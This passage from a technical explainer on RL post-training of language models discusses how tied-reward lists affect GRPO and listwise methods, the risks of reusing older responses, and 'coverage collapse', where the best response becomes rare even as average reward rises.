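A list whose responses all have the same reward contributes nothing to the first step of GRPO, SoftmaxGRPO or either listwise method. With eight responses per prompt, such lists make up 92% of all lists if the model succeeds 1% of the time, under 1% if it succeeds half the time, and 43% if it succeeds 90% of the time. Changing the loss can't extract information from them, but longer lists or better-chosen prompts would make them rarer.

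As in offline training, tied lists can still keep the model from drifting once other lists have moved it. The KL penalty has a similar effect in Kaddour's version of GRPO. When Kaddour excluded tied lists from that version, its error rose from 6.3% to 29.7%. Developers who filter out tied lists, as DAPO does, may therefore need some other restraint if they go over each batch several times.

### Reusing older responses

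Generating responses takes a lot of compute, so developers want to keep training on each one for longer. Qu and colleagues' method already allows for responses from an older model, but they warn that the ratio of a response's likelihood under the current model to its likelihood under the older one can become extreme.

Suppose the model has changed since it wrote two responses of 1,000 tokens each, and the average log ratio per token is now 0.01 higher for one than for the other. Summing the log ratios over tokens gives scores that differ by 10. The list probabilities are then 0.99995 and 0.00005 before any training on the pair, and almost no grade can give the second response meaningful weight. Averaging over tokens avoids this but gives a different solution, as described earlier. Kaddour expects heavier reuse of responses to need corrections from the wider literature on off-policy learning.

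Another option is to build the target around the older sampling policy itself. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) describes token-level methods that do this, with the older policy serving as both the reference for the KL penalty and the policy to improve on. Building on an older policy slows progress. If the responses are always one round old and every update is exact, each target tilts the policy from one round earlier towards reward once, so the model advances at half the speed.

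### Losing good responses while the reward rises

Online training also risks making a response so rare that it stops appearing in the lists. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, prove that a response can become this rare even without sampling noise. They study REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient behind PPO and GRPO, in a model with a separate logit for each response. In their example, the starting model gives the best response at least one time in six. The average reward rises throughout training, but the best response first becomes exponentially rare and then takes exponentially many steps to recover. They call this coverage collapse. A KL penalty towards the starting model doesn't prevent it, because a penalty weak enough to permit a near-optimal model is too weak to protect the best response.

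To see how the decline begins, suppose three responses have rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0 and probabilities of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. The policy gradient changes each logit in proportion to the response's probability times the difference between its reward and the average. The second response's logit rises more than the best one's because the second response is seven times as likely. A small step of size η therefore raises the average reward but makes the best response less likely, with the three log-probabilities changing by −0.030η, +0.062η and −0.203η.

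Huang and colleagues show that resetting the reference to the latest model can prevent the collapse. The target policy in each round is then proportional to $\pi_t e^{r/\alpha}$, where $\pi_t$ is the model at the start of the round. The methods of Kaddour and of Qu and colleagues use the same kind of target within each list. Reaching this target would always make the best response more likely. In the example, at α = 1, its probability would rise from 0.10 to 0.12.

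The guarantee holds only if the model gets close to the target in every round, and a single gradient step doesn't get it there. In the same example, one small cross-entropy step on very long lists changes the best response's log-probability by −0.016η, so that response still becomes less likely, though more slowly. The theorem's condition is also strict, since with ten rounds and a starting model that gives the best response one time in six, the KL divergence from the target must be below 0.00001 at the end of each round. Huang and colleagues prove that stylised versions of PPO and GRPO with resets can meet such a condition, as can methods that fit log ratios to rewards by squared error. There is no such guarantee for taking one or two clipped steps per round, as Qu and colleagues do.

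The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the listwise methods may preserve good responses without meeting it. Qu and colleagues' results on one benchmark, AMC23, fit that possibility. GRPO raised the 8B model's average accuracy from 46.5% to 63.8%, but the share of problems the model solved at least once in 32 attempts fell from 84.3% to 79.1%. Training with the forward KL raised both figures, to 69.1% and 95.1%. GRPO's drop is only about two problems out of 40, so it could also be due to chance.
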